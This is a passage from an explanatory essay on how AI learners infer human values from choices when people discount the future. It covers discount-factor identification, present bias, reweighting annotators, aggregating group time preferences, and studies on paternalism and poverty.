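Cao and colleagues also point out that many IRL methods implicitly treat the person as myopic, because they assume that the probability of an action depends only on its immediate reward. A designer may therefore build in extreme short-sightedness without intending to. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and estimates one representative of them. This gives the learner a well-defined target, but if one candidate favours dinner and another favours sweets, the choice of representative determines which food the learner provides.

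### How economists estimate discount factors

A learner rarely knows a person's discount factor in advance. Economists face the same difficulty when they model decisions such as when to replace a car or fill a prescription. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that, without further restrictions, any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can explain the observed choices if the values can be adjusted to fit. Many researchers therefore assume a plausible factor, such as 0.95, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) note in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. This is risky because estimated factors differ considerably between populations and between kinds of choices.

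The usual remedy is to find something that changes a person's future payoffs but not their current ones, which is called an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord describe an example from Medicare Part D, the prescription drug insurance for older Americans. In the data, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same at $1,500 of spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 it leaves them much closer to paying full price. Patients who look ahead will cut back before they reach the threshold, while patients who don't will cut back only once the price rises.

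Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from values very close to one, an exclusion restriction generally leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, though sometimes there are several. In one of their numerical examples, factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. A weak reaction to a change in future prospects could come from someone who cares little about a large change or someone who cares a lot about a small one. The learner can't observe how large the change is for the person, because it includes the value of later decisions, which depends on the same unknown discount factor.

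This problem disappears for some final decisions, such as selling a house. It also doesn't arise with the two dinners, since the child makes no later decision that affects the benefit. Magnac and Thesmar had already shown how to find a single discount factor using a different restriction, which requires two situations where a particular comparison between whole sequences of choices gives the same result. Abbring and Daljord consider this difficult to check in practice.

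Real applications often need additional assumptions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that studies using exclusion restrictions have also assumed, for example, a specific formula for payoffs. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that every discount factor becomes possible again if researchers assume almost nothing about the random part of people's choices. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that choices with no randomness at all are less informative. A child who never picks dinner shows only that the product of the discount factor and the later benefit is below 2.

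Exclusion restrictions have the advantage that data can contradict them. If people seemed to value the slower dinner's benefit more than the ordinary dinner's, no discount factor below one would fit. That would show that something in the learner's model was wrong, but it wouldn't identify the error.

### When impatience is not constant

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) drops the assumption of a constant discount factor. The person can discount the future in any way, including hyperbolically, as long as the learner knows how they do it. The person may also be naive about future changes of mind, anticipate them, or stick to the original plan regardless.

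They prove that, even with unlimited data, behaviour in almost any single environment leaves the reward function too ambiguous to predict what the person would do if they discounted the next period differently. This seriously limits a learner meant to pursue a child's values with an adult's foresight. For example, the child values the two dinners equally, one worth 1 now and 4 later and the other worth 1.6 now and 1 later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 4.6 and the second 2.5, so only the first beats sweets.

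The theorem guarantees that an alternative reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. Observing the person in other environments can also rule out alternatives, as the slower dinner does for a child with a known constant factor.

The slower dinner can still mislead a learner that wrongly assumes constant discounting. A child with a strong present bias might multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by about 0.22, then discount it by an ordinary 0.9 per period. To this child, a benefit of 4 looks worth 0.8 after one period and 0.72 after two. The figures are the same for the child who discounts like a parent and gains only 0.89 from dinner. The learner would therefore conclude that dinner does this child little good and would serve sweets, although the benefit is really 4.

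We could tell the children apart by asking both to choose one period in advance. With neither meal available immediately, the present-biased child would pick the ordinary dinner 58% of the time, and the child who gains little from it would pick it 25% of the time. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a related strategy, combining exclusion restrictions at two dates to get two equations for the two unknowns, the present bias and the ordinary discount factor.

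### Short records hide long plans

These methods work best when the learner can follow the same person through many choices. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans argue that learners will more often have short records of many different people. If half the plates at a family's table hold dinner on any given night, half the family may always eat dinner, or everyone may eat it every other night, and a learner that sees only one night cannot tell which.

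Short records also undermine the test with the slower dinner. Suppose the learner has one choice from each of many people. Nine-tenths of them are children, but the records don't show which ones. Across the group, 29% choose the ordinary dinner and 20% choose the slower one. A learner that treats these as the choices of one typical person will estimate a discount factor of 0.56 and a later benefit of 2.0, neither of which is correct for anyone in the group. Even if it counts the later benefit in full, it will value dinner almost exactly as much as sweets, when the true values are 5 for dinner and 3 for sweets.

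Some companies have long records of individuals, but these omit much of what people do offline. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes online most days. The company's records may include all that reading but leave out the exam and the internship the student earned by doing well on it.

A learner that misses the end of a plan can misread the earlier steps. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong account of what the person wants. The error would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the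 wrong model would predict that the person ignores it.

Richer data might reveal the goal, since people who study for an exam do it differently from people who read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Simple models that treated sentences as chains of words predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure, even though the grammatical models were closer to how language works.

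Long records can also mislead a learner that doesn't allow for procrastination. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A perfect planner would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains nothing. A learner that assumes good planning with random errors is therefore very confident after six days that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the learner's estimate of how much she cares rises only to about where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

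### What commitment and regret can add

Suppose the learner establishes that a child has a constant discount factor of 0.2 and that dinner brings a later benefit of 4. The child's choices still would not show whether the factor reflects short-sightedness or a preference for the present that the child would keep on reflection, because both kinds of children would make the same choices at every delay and from every menu.

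Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about Bob, a smoker who would carry on smoking even if a treatment could reliably help him quit. A theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. But he may be in denial about the health effects, or believe that he would relapse anyway, in which case the theory would be wrong about his values.

Commitment devices, which people use to restrict their own future choices, offer one kind of further evidence. Skalse and Abate give an example that shows who would want one. Joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 one period later, and the benefit one period after that is 30. Someone who discounts hyperbolically values the whole plan at

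−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

before joining. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person pays for the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join, so a learner might mistakenly conclude that they have no interest in fitness.

Now suppose the gym offers a contract with a fine of 2 for not exercising. The fine makes exercising better than going home, so the sophisticated person joins and follows the plan. Signing the contract reveals a conflict that staying at home had hidden, just as the limits people set on their own phone use did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. A naive person already expects to exercise, so they have no reason to pay extra for such a contract. Low demand for commitment therefore doesn't show that people have no self-control problems.

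Demand for commitment is even less informative about a child with a constant discount factor of 0.2. This child never changes their mind merely because time passes, so they never want to bind their future self, whether their impatience is an error or a value. When people do want commitment, it shows that their earlier and later preferences conflict, but not which preference is right. For example, someone may sign a contract to exercise because they expect not to want to when they have to get up in the morning.

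Regret has a different weakness. By the time dinner's later benefit would have arrived, the child who ate sweets has already had the pleasure and is now missing a benefit worth 4. They might well wish they had eaten dinner, even if they understood and accepted this loss when they chose. Almost anyone would prefer to avoid a loss once they have already had the pleasure they accepted it for.

The child's next choice would be more informative. If they switch to dinner after experiencing the consequences, they probably hadn't understood or imagined them the first time. If they choose sweets again, they may have a settled preference for the present, or they may be like Bob, who repeats a choice he doesn't value.

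Steinhardt and Evans mention that evidence could also come from how people choose when they take time to think, consult experts or try out the options first. If a child consistently chose dinner under these conditions, a designer would have good reason to treat the quick choice of sweets as a mistake. The designer would still be assuming that careful choices reveal the child's values better than quick ones. That assumption is plausible, but it is normative in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and more records of what the child eats could not confirm it.

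## What weighting can and cannot correct

Return to the table with nine children and one parent, and to the learner that wrongly assumes everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the designer gives each of the parent's choices a weight of w and each child's choice a weight of 1. The learner then fits the weighted share of dinners,

(9 × 0.2315 + w × 0.8320) / (9 + w),

and works out dinner's later benefit from it as before. The last column below adds the immediate value of 1 to 0.9 times the estimated benefit.

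| Parent's weight | Weighted share of dinners | Estimated later benefit | Estimated value of dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1.24 | 2.11 |
| 7.3 | 50% | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 53% | 2.36 | 3.13 |
| 45 | 73% | 3.34 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 3.96 | 4.56 |
| Children ignored | 83% | 4.00 | 4.60 |

The learner serves dinner only if the parent's weight is more than 7.3 times a child's. At nine times, the parent has as much influence as all the children together. The learner then serves dinner, but it estimates the later benefit at 2.36 when the true figure is 4. If somebody adds a treat worth 4 now and nothing later, the learner picks the treat, because it values dinner at 3.13 instead of its true value of 4.6.

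A weight of about 45 would correct that decision, but a menu with a treat worth 4.5 would need about 365. The estimate approaches 4 only as the children's weight relative to the parent's approaches zero. A designer who tunes the weight until it gives the right decision on one menu therefore has no reason to trust it on the next.

Weighting some people heavily also wastes data. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten people with equal weights count as ten. If the parent has a weight of 9 and the other nine people each have a weight of 1, the group counts as 3.6 people. If the parent's weight is 45, the group counts as 1.4.

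A designer who gives children less weight because they are short-sighted also loses some good evidence. If two dinners are equally good for children later, short sight cannot distort the comparison, and nine children are a better guide than one parent to which dinner children enjoy. But a lower weight on each child reduces that child's influence on both questions, what children enjoy and what is good for them later.

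### The limit on any set of weights

The learner makes one prediction for everybody and adjusts its estimate of the later benefit until the prediction matches the weighted share of dinners. That share always lies between 23% and 83%, so the estimate lies between the ones the learner would get from each group alone, 0.89 from the children and 4 from the parent.

If parents are short-sighted too, with a discount factor of 0.6, dinner's later benefit looks worth 2.4 to them. The learner divides this by 0.9 and gets 2.67, and no set of weights can produce a higher estimate. The learner would serve dinner instead of sweets if the parent had a weight above 24.5, but it would choose the treat worth 4 over dinner whatever the weights. If the parents' factor were below 0.5, they would prefer sweets themselves, and no weights would make the learner serve dinner.

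Getting around the limit takes information the designer doesn't have. A negative weight for the children could push the estimate above the parents', but it would treat a child's choice of sweets as evidence that dinner is better. If the learner ignored the children and assumed that the parents' rationality coefficient was 0.25 instead of 1, it would arrive at exactly 4, but the designer would need to know the answer already to choose 0.25.

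The forum reader's remedy of giving some people more influence would work for global warming only if some group already had enough foresight, which is less likely when the harm is far off. Suppose the learner assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.99, and the most far-sighted people alive have one of 0.97. Even if it learned only from them, it would estimate a harm fifty years away at (0.97/0.99)⁵⁰, or 36%, of its true size, and a harm a century away at only 13%. If nearly everyone is short-sighted, the correction has to come from outside the pooled choices, for example from a model of people's foresight or from climate scientists' estimates of the damage.

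### When reliability scores favour short sight

A designer can estimate weights from the data instead of setting them by hand, on the theory that reliable people deserve more influence. One sign of reliability is giving the same answer twice. If a person choosing between two options picks dinner with probability p, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Discount factor | Chance of choosing dinner | Chance of the same answer twice |
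|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 72% |

The most consistent person in the table ignores the future completely, so they have no reason to turn down sweets. The parent with a factor of 0.6 values the two options almost equally and chooses between them nearly at random. A filter for consistency would keep the person who ignores the future and might well drop that parent.

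Ghafouri and colleagues, who found many annotators inconsistent, list several signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes. A child who reliably chooses sweets could show all of these. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that consistency checks can miss a misunderstood question. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look reliable even if the designer meant "emotionally supportive". They recommend other tests for this, such as comparing how different groups respond to the same item or asking annotators how they understood it. Asking might also reveal that a child has been consistently answering "which is nicer now?" when the designer meant "which is better for you?"

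Estimating rationality coefficients can make the result worse than counting everyone equally. Suppose the learner estimates a coefficient for each person together with the shared reward, and does not allow negative coefficients. It can then explain the table in two ways. Either sweets are better, the children choose fairly reliably and the parent chooses at random, or dinner is better, the parent chooses reliably and the children choose at random. After ten choices each, typical data would be about 80,000 times more likely under the first explanation, because there are nine children and only one parent. The learner then sets the parent's coefficient to zero. If it takes the children's coefficient to be 1, its estimate of the later benefit falls from 1.24 to 0.89.

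Methods that score people by agreement go wrong in a similar way. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden "true preference". Their method alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates how probable each answer is to be the true preference, given how each annotator tends to answer.
2. It re-estimates each annotator's tendencies, given those probabilities. For each possible true preference, it calculates how often the annotator gave each answer.

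When the estimates settle, an annotator's reliability score is their average rate of matching the inferred truth.

Suppose the ten people at the table compare many pairs of meals like sweets and dinner, with no ties and the healthy meal listed first half the time. Starting from the majority's answers, the method would infer that sweets are the true preference and estimate that each child is right 77% of the time and the parent 17% of the time. Like the log-odds weights described earlier, it would then treat each of the parent's votes as evidence for the opposite answer. The parent's choice of dinner would multiply the odds for sweets by about 5, while a child's choice of sweets would multiply them by only 3.3.

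The data fit equally well if dinner is the true preference, with parents right 83% of the time and children 23%. The method's starting guess determines which explanation it reaches, and that guess is usually the majority's answer. In this example, the method would return the parents' answer only if parents made up more than about 45% of the group.

Huang and colleagues also use the reliability scores to decide how strongly the model should learn from each comparison. They calculate

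consistency = 1 − entropy of the weighted vote,

which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the vote is evenly split. If nine children choose sweets and the parent chooses dinner, equal weights give a consistency of 0.53. With the reliability scores as weights, it rises to 0.84, so the model learns more confidently from the comparison it has misunderstood. A final rescaling softens the effect, since even an evenly split comparison keeps half of the maximum weight.

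Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of conflicting answers and need not be the one objectively correct answer. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. Agreement is a sensible guide when annotators are tired or careless, because their mistakes then tend to differ, but it is a poor guide when most of them share a bias. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and a method that gives dissenters less weight can make this worse.

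### Depleting what people want to preserve

People can use up a shared resource that most of them want to keep, even if nobody misjudges the future. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. The pool refills for the next generation if they take no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later generations get nothing. After each generation, there is an 80% chance of another one.

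Players gain nothing for themselves by leaving units in the pool, so a purely selfish player takes 20 units however far ahead they look. Most players were not purely selfish, since 68% took 10 or fewer. But the pool survived the first generation in only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, and none had survived by the fourth.

In another version, each player voted on how much to take, and everyone took the median of the votes. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. The share of players choosing 10 or fewer rose to 88%, which Hauser and colleagues attribute partly to people who will hold back only if others do.

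A simplified calculation separates the rule's direct effect from its effect on people's willingness to cooperate. Suppose cooperators always choose 10, everyone else chooses 20, and players decide independently.

| Share of cooperators | Pool survives if each player decides alone | Pool survives under a median vote |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

Without voting, a pool survives only if all five players cooperate, while under a median vote three are enough. Switching to a median vote would therefore raise a pool's chance of surviving one generation from 15% to 81%, without changing what any player wanted.

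A learner that watched only the pools in the first version would conclude that people wanted to exhaust them. Watching each player's choice would be better, but still misleading. Suppose the pool's survival is worth V units to a player. Taking 10 instead of 20 means giving up 10 units for certain, but it saves the pool only if all four other players hold back, which happens about 21% of the time (0.68⁴). The player should therefore hold back only if V is above about 47. If the player took 20, a learner that assumed the player controlled the outcome would infer that V was below 10.

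Voting removes this problem. A vote for 10 changes the result only when the other four players are evenly split, and in that case it makes the player give up 10 units and saves the pool. The player should therefore vote for 10 whenever V is above 10, whatever they expect the others to do. So a learner would get a more accurate picture of these people from their votes than from what they take.

In the first version of the game, a patient player and an impatient one will both take 20 if they expect the others to empty the pool, so giving the patient player more weight does not help. Using the right discount factors would not help either, because the learner needs to know how much each player thought their own choice could affect the outcome. The learner needs to know the same about the drivers who warm the planet without wanting to.

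The game has limits as a model of climate policy. Its players knew exactly how much they could take before the pool failed. They were also deciding whether to be generous to strangers, which is different from caring about their own later lives. And voting worked because most players were cooperators, whereas at the family table the median vote would be for sweets. If only 40% of players cooperated, the same calculation gives a pool about a 32% chance of surviving one generation under a vote.

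The vote also had to bind everyone. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players ignore it, pools did much worse. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted fifteen generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. They also found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but a correlation across 128 countries is weak evidence that voting is the reason.

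### Adding up objectives instead of pooling choices

A designer could also estimate each person's values and discount factor separately, then build a system that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's objectives. Liu and colleagues think the central challenge for statisticians is choosing what to estimate. They ask whether the target should be an average, a separate reward for each person or subgroup, or some robust compromise.

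Adding up people's objectives gives patient people more influence over the distant future, even if everyone has the same weight. For example, if two equally weighted people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95, a benefit t periods away counts for (0.5ᵗ + 0.95ᵗ) / 2.

| Periods of delay | Impatient person | Patient person | Group | Group's average factor per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
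| 2 | 0.250 | 0.903 | 0.576 | 0.759 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.300 | 0.887 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.937 |

As the horizon lengthens, the group's average discount factor approaches the patient person's, 0.95. The impatient person cares little about outcomes more than ten periods away, so the patient person's wishes almost entirely decide the group's choices about them. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that any weighted sum behaves this way as long as the most patient member has some weight.

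The group still prefers sweets to dinner. With equal weights, the average discount factor for nine children and one parent over one period is 0.27, so the group values dinner at 1 + 0.27 × 4 = 2.08, compared with 3 for sweets. The parent's preferences would dominate a choice between benefits at two distant dates, but sweets are available now, and the children care about the present as much as the parent does.

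### Groups that change their minds

A group whose discount factor rises with delay can reverse its own plans. In Jackson and Yariv's example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They must choose together between 10 units of benefit each today and 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the pair, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the pair plans to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they take the 10 instead.

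Both people are consistent, since Constantine always wants the earlier benefit and Patience always wants the later one. Valued today, waiting means Constantine loses 2.5 and Patience gains 2. Valued a day earlier, his loss shrinks by half to 1.25, but her gain shrinks only to 1.6, so her gain is larger than his loss.

Jackson and Yariv prove that when members have different discount factors, no set of weights or other smooth formula for combining their utilities can both respect unanimous agreement and be time-consistent, unless it follows one member and ignores the rest. Under voting, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states both results. In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv also asked people to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed a present bias,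 and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

A learner that treats a population as one person can find a bias that none of its members has. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equally weighted sum of their utilities discounts a benefit t periods away by a factor of 1/(1 + t), the same hyperbolic formula that Evans and colleagues used for a single inconsistent person. This may be part of why GPT-4o, which learned from many people's writing, discounts hyperbolically.

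For an AI that acts repeatedly, the consequences can be worse than one broken plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that adds up two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
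| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that, under standard axioms of rational choice, a reward that depends only on the current situation cannot in general prevent this when the objectives have different discount factors, so the agent has to keep track of the past.

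*Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes two properties that are hard to tell apart in an individual. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best later, and time invariance means that preferences do not depend on the date. A group can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. Constantine and Patience could start with equal weights on the day they make the plan, then multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every day instead of resetting the weights. On the next day, his weight is 0.5 and hers is 0.8, so they still compare 13 with 13.35 and wait as planned.

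Pitis's remedy works similarly and requires the agent to remember only one extra number per objective. But it disadvantages impatient people. After ten days, Constantine's weight is about 1% of Patience's, although he cares about that day's meal as much as he ever did. Pitis also describes a compromise that gives up some consistency to be fairer between generations.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

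Economists face the same question when they decide how much to discount the damage from climate change. They usually work with discount rates, where a rate of 1% a year means a discount factor of about 0.99. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that a planner who does not know what the right rate will be should average the discount factors, not the rates.

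Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At 1%, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £37 today, and at 7% as about 9p. The average is £18, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give less than £2. The further away the damage, the closer the combined rate gets to 1%, because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average.

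Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001) applied this method to a survey of 2,160 economists. The combined rate fell over time even though each economist had named a single constant rate. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, point out that the survey question was ambiguous. Some economists may have given their ethical view of how much future people should count, while others may have forecast interest rates.

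If the answers are ethical views, asking more people does not remove the disagreement, and Weitzman's method is defensible. It gives a discount rate of 4% for the near future and 1.27% over 400 years. Other rules are also possible, such as a majority vote, which would typically pick the median answer. If the answers are forecasts of the same future rate, their errors partly cancel out, so the average becomes more accurate as more people answer, and the combined rate falls much less over time. Freeman and Groom show that even if the 2,160 economists provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. This matters for policy because Weitzman's method puts the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon three times as high.

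The designer at the family table has to make a similar distinction, because adding up the children's objectives with a discount factor of 0.2 is defensible only if that factor reflects a present preference rather than short sight.

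## Do people with authority or patience judge better for others?

Giving the parent more weight helps the children only if the parent judges better for them than they judge for themselves. The calculations so far assumed that the parent does. Real parents, managers and officials may look further ahead than the people they decide for, but they may also misread what those people want or favor their own interests.

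### Choices made under authority

When a child eats dinner because a parent insisted, the meal is evidence of the parent's choice and not of the child's taste. Suppose the parent insists on dinner every other night, and on the remaining nights the child decides and picks dinner 23% of the time. The child then eats dinner on about 62% of nights. A learner that knows the child's discount factor is 0.2, but assumes the child chose every dinner, will estimate dinner's later benefit at 12.4 instead of 4. If it knows the benefit and estimates the discount factor, it will get 0.62 instead of 0.2 and conclude that the child looks fairly far ahead. Leaving out the nights when the parent insisted would correct both estimates, but only if the records show who decided.

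*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake, where a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

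Some of these mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a child is allowed only liver or cabbage, hates both, and picks cabbage because it is slightly less horrible. If the learner thinks the options were cabbage, pasta and sweets, it will conclude that cabbage is the child's favourite of the three, when it is actually the least favourite. If the learner had also included liver, it would at least have learned that the child prefers cabbage to liver.

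Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava and tested five kinds of error in the learner's list of the person's options, with 24 trials of each. They measured loss by comparing each learner's results with those of a learner that had the correct list. The average loss was 2.06 when the learner left out some of the person's real options and added a better one that the person didn't have, an error that resembles the cabbage example. It was 0.23 when the learner listed all the real options and added a better one, and close to zero for the other three kinds. The median loss was zero for all five kinds, so most errors did no harm but a few caused large losses.

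They suggest that designers should err toward assuming people had more options than they really did, rather than fewer. A longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person picked, which stops the learner from mistaking the worst option for the best. But this only works if the person had at least two options. A child ordered to eat dinner has only one, so adding sweets to the list leads the learner to conclude wrongly that the child chose dinner over sweets.

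Even a learner with a correct list of people's options can misjudge their values if they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Gabriel's worry about learning from people who have become reconciled to deprivation was about these adaptive preferences. For example, an employee whose manager has refused every request to work from home may come to prefer the office. If the manager then offers a choice, the employee stays in the office, and a learner with the right options and the right discount factor infers that working from home is worth little to this person. Giving the manager more weight would not help, because the manager's refusals produced the employee's preference and the two now appear to agree.

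A designer could let the employee try working from home for a month and then choose again. A change of mind would suggest that the earlier preference was an adaptation, but it could also mean that the month had created a new habit.

### Why people restrict impatient choices

Giving the parent more weight is meant to correct for the children's short-sightedness. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) tested whether people who restrict others' choices are trying to correct for short-sightedness too. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 people decided which of three payment options a later participant could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months; €2 today plus €12 in six months; or €4 today plus €2 in six months. The deciders gained nothing from their decisions, and they could send advice instead of removing an option.

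Deciders withheld the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time, and 38% of them never withheld anything. When they restricted the menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the other person 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time. Many people would agree with them about this menu, since anyone who takes the €4 gives up €13 in six months' time.

The researchers then delayed all the payments by a week, so that nothing was available immediately. Deciders chose more patiently for themselves and expected others to do the same. But they didn't relax their restrictions on others, as they should have if they had been protecting people from the pull of immediate money. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that deciders disapprove of impatience in general. However, deciders may have thought that people undervalue all later payments, in which case a week's delay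 would have given them no reason to relax the restrictions.

Deciders did pay attention to what people said about themselves. They let an impatient person who was happy to be that way take about €0.31 more today than an impatient person who often regretted their decisions. So when they had the information, they made some allowance for the difference between preferring money sooner and being shortsighted.

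Without that information, deciders relied on their own ideals. The patient ones were the strictest, whereas the impatient ones would have been if deciders had been removing options that they themselves found hard to resist. Among people who restricted at all, the most patient decider allowed others about €1.04 less today than the least patient, when the largest possible difference was about €5. When deciders had to pick a single option for someone else, the difference grew to €1.59.

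Deciders also assumed that other people were like them. The least patient deciders expected others to take about €1.27 more today than the most patient deciders expected. So patient deciders more often underestimated how many people their rules would affect (29.5% of the most patient quarter, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter). The restrictions still affected few people. On average, deciders who restricted others expected to block 9.5% of choices, but their rules would have blocked 5.6%.

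The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies, where lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes elsewhere. Ambuehl and colleagues also cite studies in which professional advisers steered clients towards the options the advisers chose for themselves.

The experiment did not measure what the recipients thought six months later, so the patient deciders may have been right about what was good for the recipients. But they did not base their view on learning about the recipients. A learner that gives patient people more weight in decisions about others will adopt their ideals along with their foresight, and it cannot distinguish the two from their choices.

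### How well people guess what benefit claimants want

People can also misjudge others when nobody is being impatient. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked Americans and Britons about using AI to decide welfare claims. The AI would usually be some weeks faster than public servants but would wrongly refuse more people. For each combination of speed and error, participants rated their preference from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (the AI). Some claimants (people who receive benefits) and non-claimants answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought the other group would. The table shows differences in points on this scale.

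| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Claimants' acceptance of AI, compared with non-claimants' | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Non-claimants' error when guessing claimants' answers | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' error when guessing non-claimants' answers | −4.8 | −0.9 |

British non-claimants expected claimants' answers to differ from their own by about 1.5 points, roughly a quarter of the true difference. American non-claimants anticipated none of the difference. British claimants were much better at judging the answers of non-claimants, the larger and more secure group, and their error was small enough to be due to chance.

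The British participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the right answer, up to 60p over the twenty questions. This gave non-claimants some incentive to try, though a weak one. Dong and colleagues found no good evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, made the guesses more accurate.

At every combination of speed and error, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, so they may simply have distrusted it. Even so, the stereotype of claimants as short-sighted would have misled a designer, who would probably have expected them to accept more errors in return for faster money.

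The errors were only a few points on a scale of 100, which would leave many decisions unchanged. Errors matter more when tastes differ widely. Suppose a parent with perfect foresight enjoys dinner at 1, while the child's enjoyment is −1.8, the same as the adult's in the earlier example. If the parent notices only a quarter of this difference, they will put the child's enjoyment at 0.3 and dinner's full value to the child at 4.3, well above the 3 for sweets. The true value is only 2.2, so the parent will choose dinner when sweets would be better for the child.

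The study gives some support to a different weighting, one that favours the people who have to live with the decision, who seldom have authority over it. In a group like the American sample, each claimant's answer would need about four times the weight of a non-claimant's for the two groups to have equal influence. Dong and colleagues recommend that governments involve claimants directly when designing these systems, instead of relying on other people's empathy.

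### How lack of money can look like short sight

A designer who wants to give patient people more weight first has to identify them. Researchers often measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, but the choice also depends on how badly people need the money.

Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 may have a bill due before payday that makes a dollar today as useful to them as $1.50 after payday. They will take $100 today over $150 next month, because the $100 is as useful as $150 after payday, while discounting reduces the value of next month's $150 to $142.50. A learner that assumes a dollar is equally useful on both dates will infer a discount factor below 0.67 and give the person a low weight.

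In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) found signs of this by randomly assigning 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 a year or less to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. About a thousand of them divided $500 between an earlier and a later cheque, and the later one sometimes earned interest. When the earlier cheque would go out that day instead of in four weeks, people surveyed before payday put $5.30 more into it, and people surveyed after payday put in $5.30 less.

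Those surveyed before payday therefore seemed more drawn to immediate cash rewards. But the researchers also tested choices about effort, offering a shorter survey within five days or a 30-minute survey within 35 days. Both groups showed some present bias in this task, with no sign that payday made a difference. If running low on money had made people less far-sighted, it should have affected both tasks. Carvalho and colleagues think it more likely that people before payday needed the cash.

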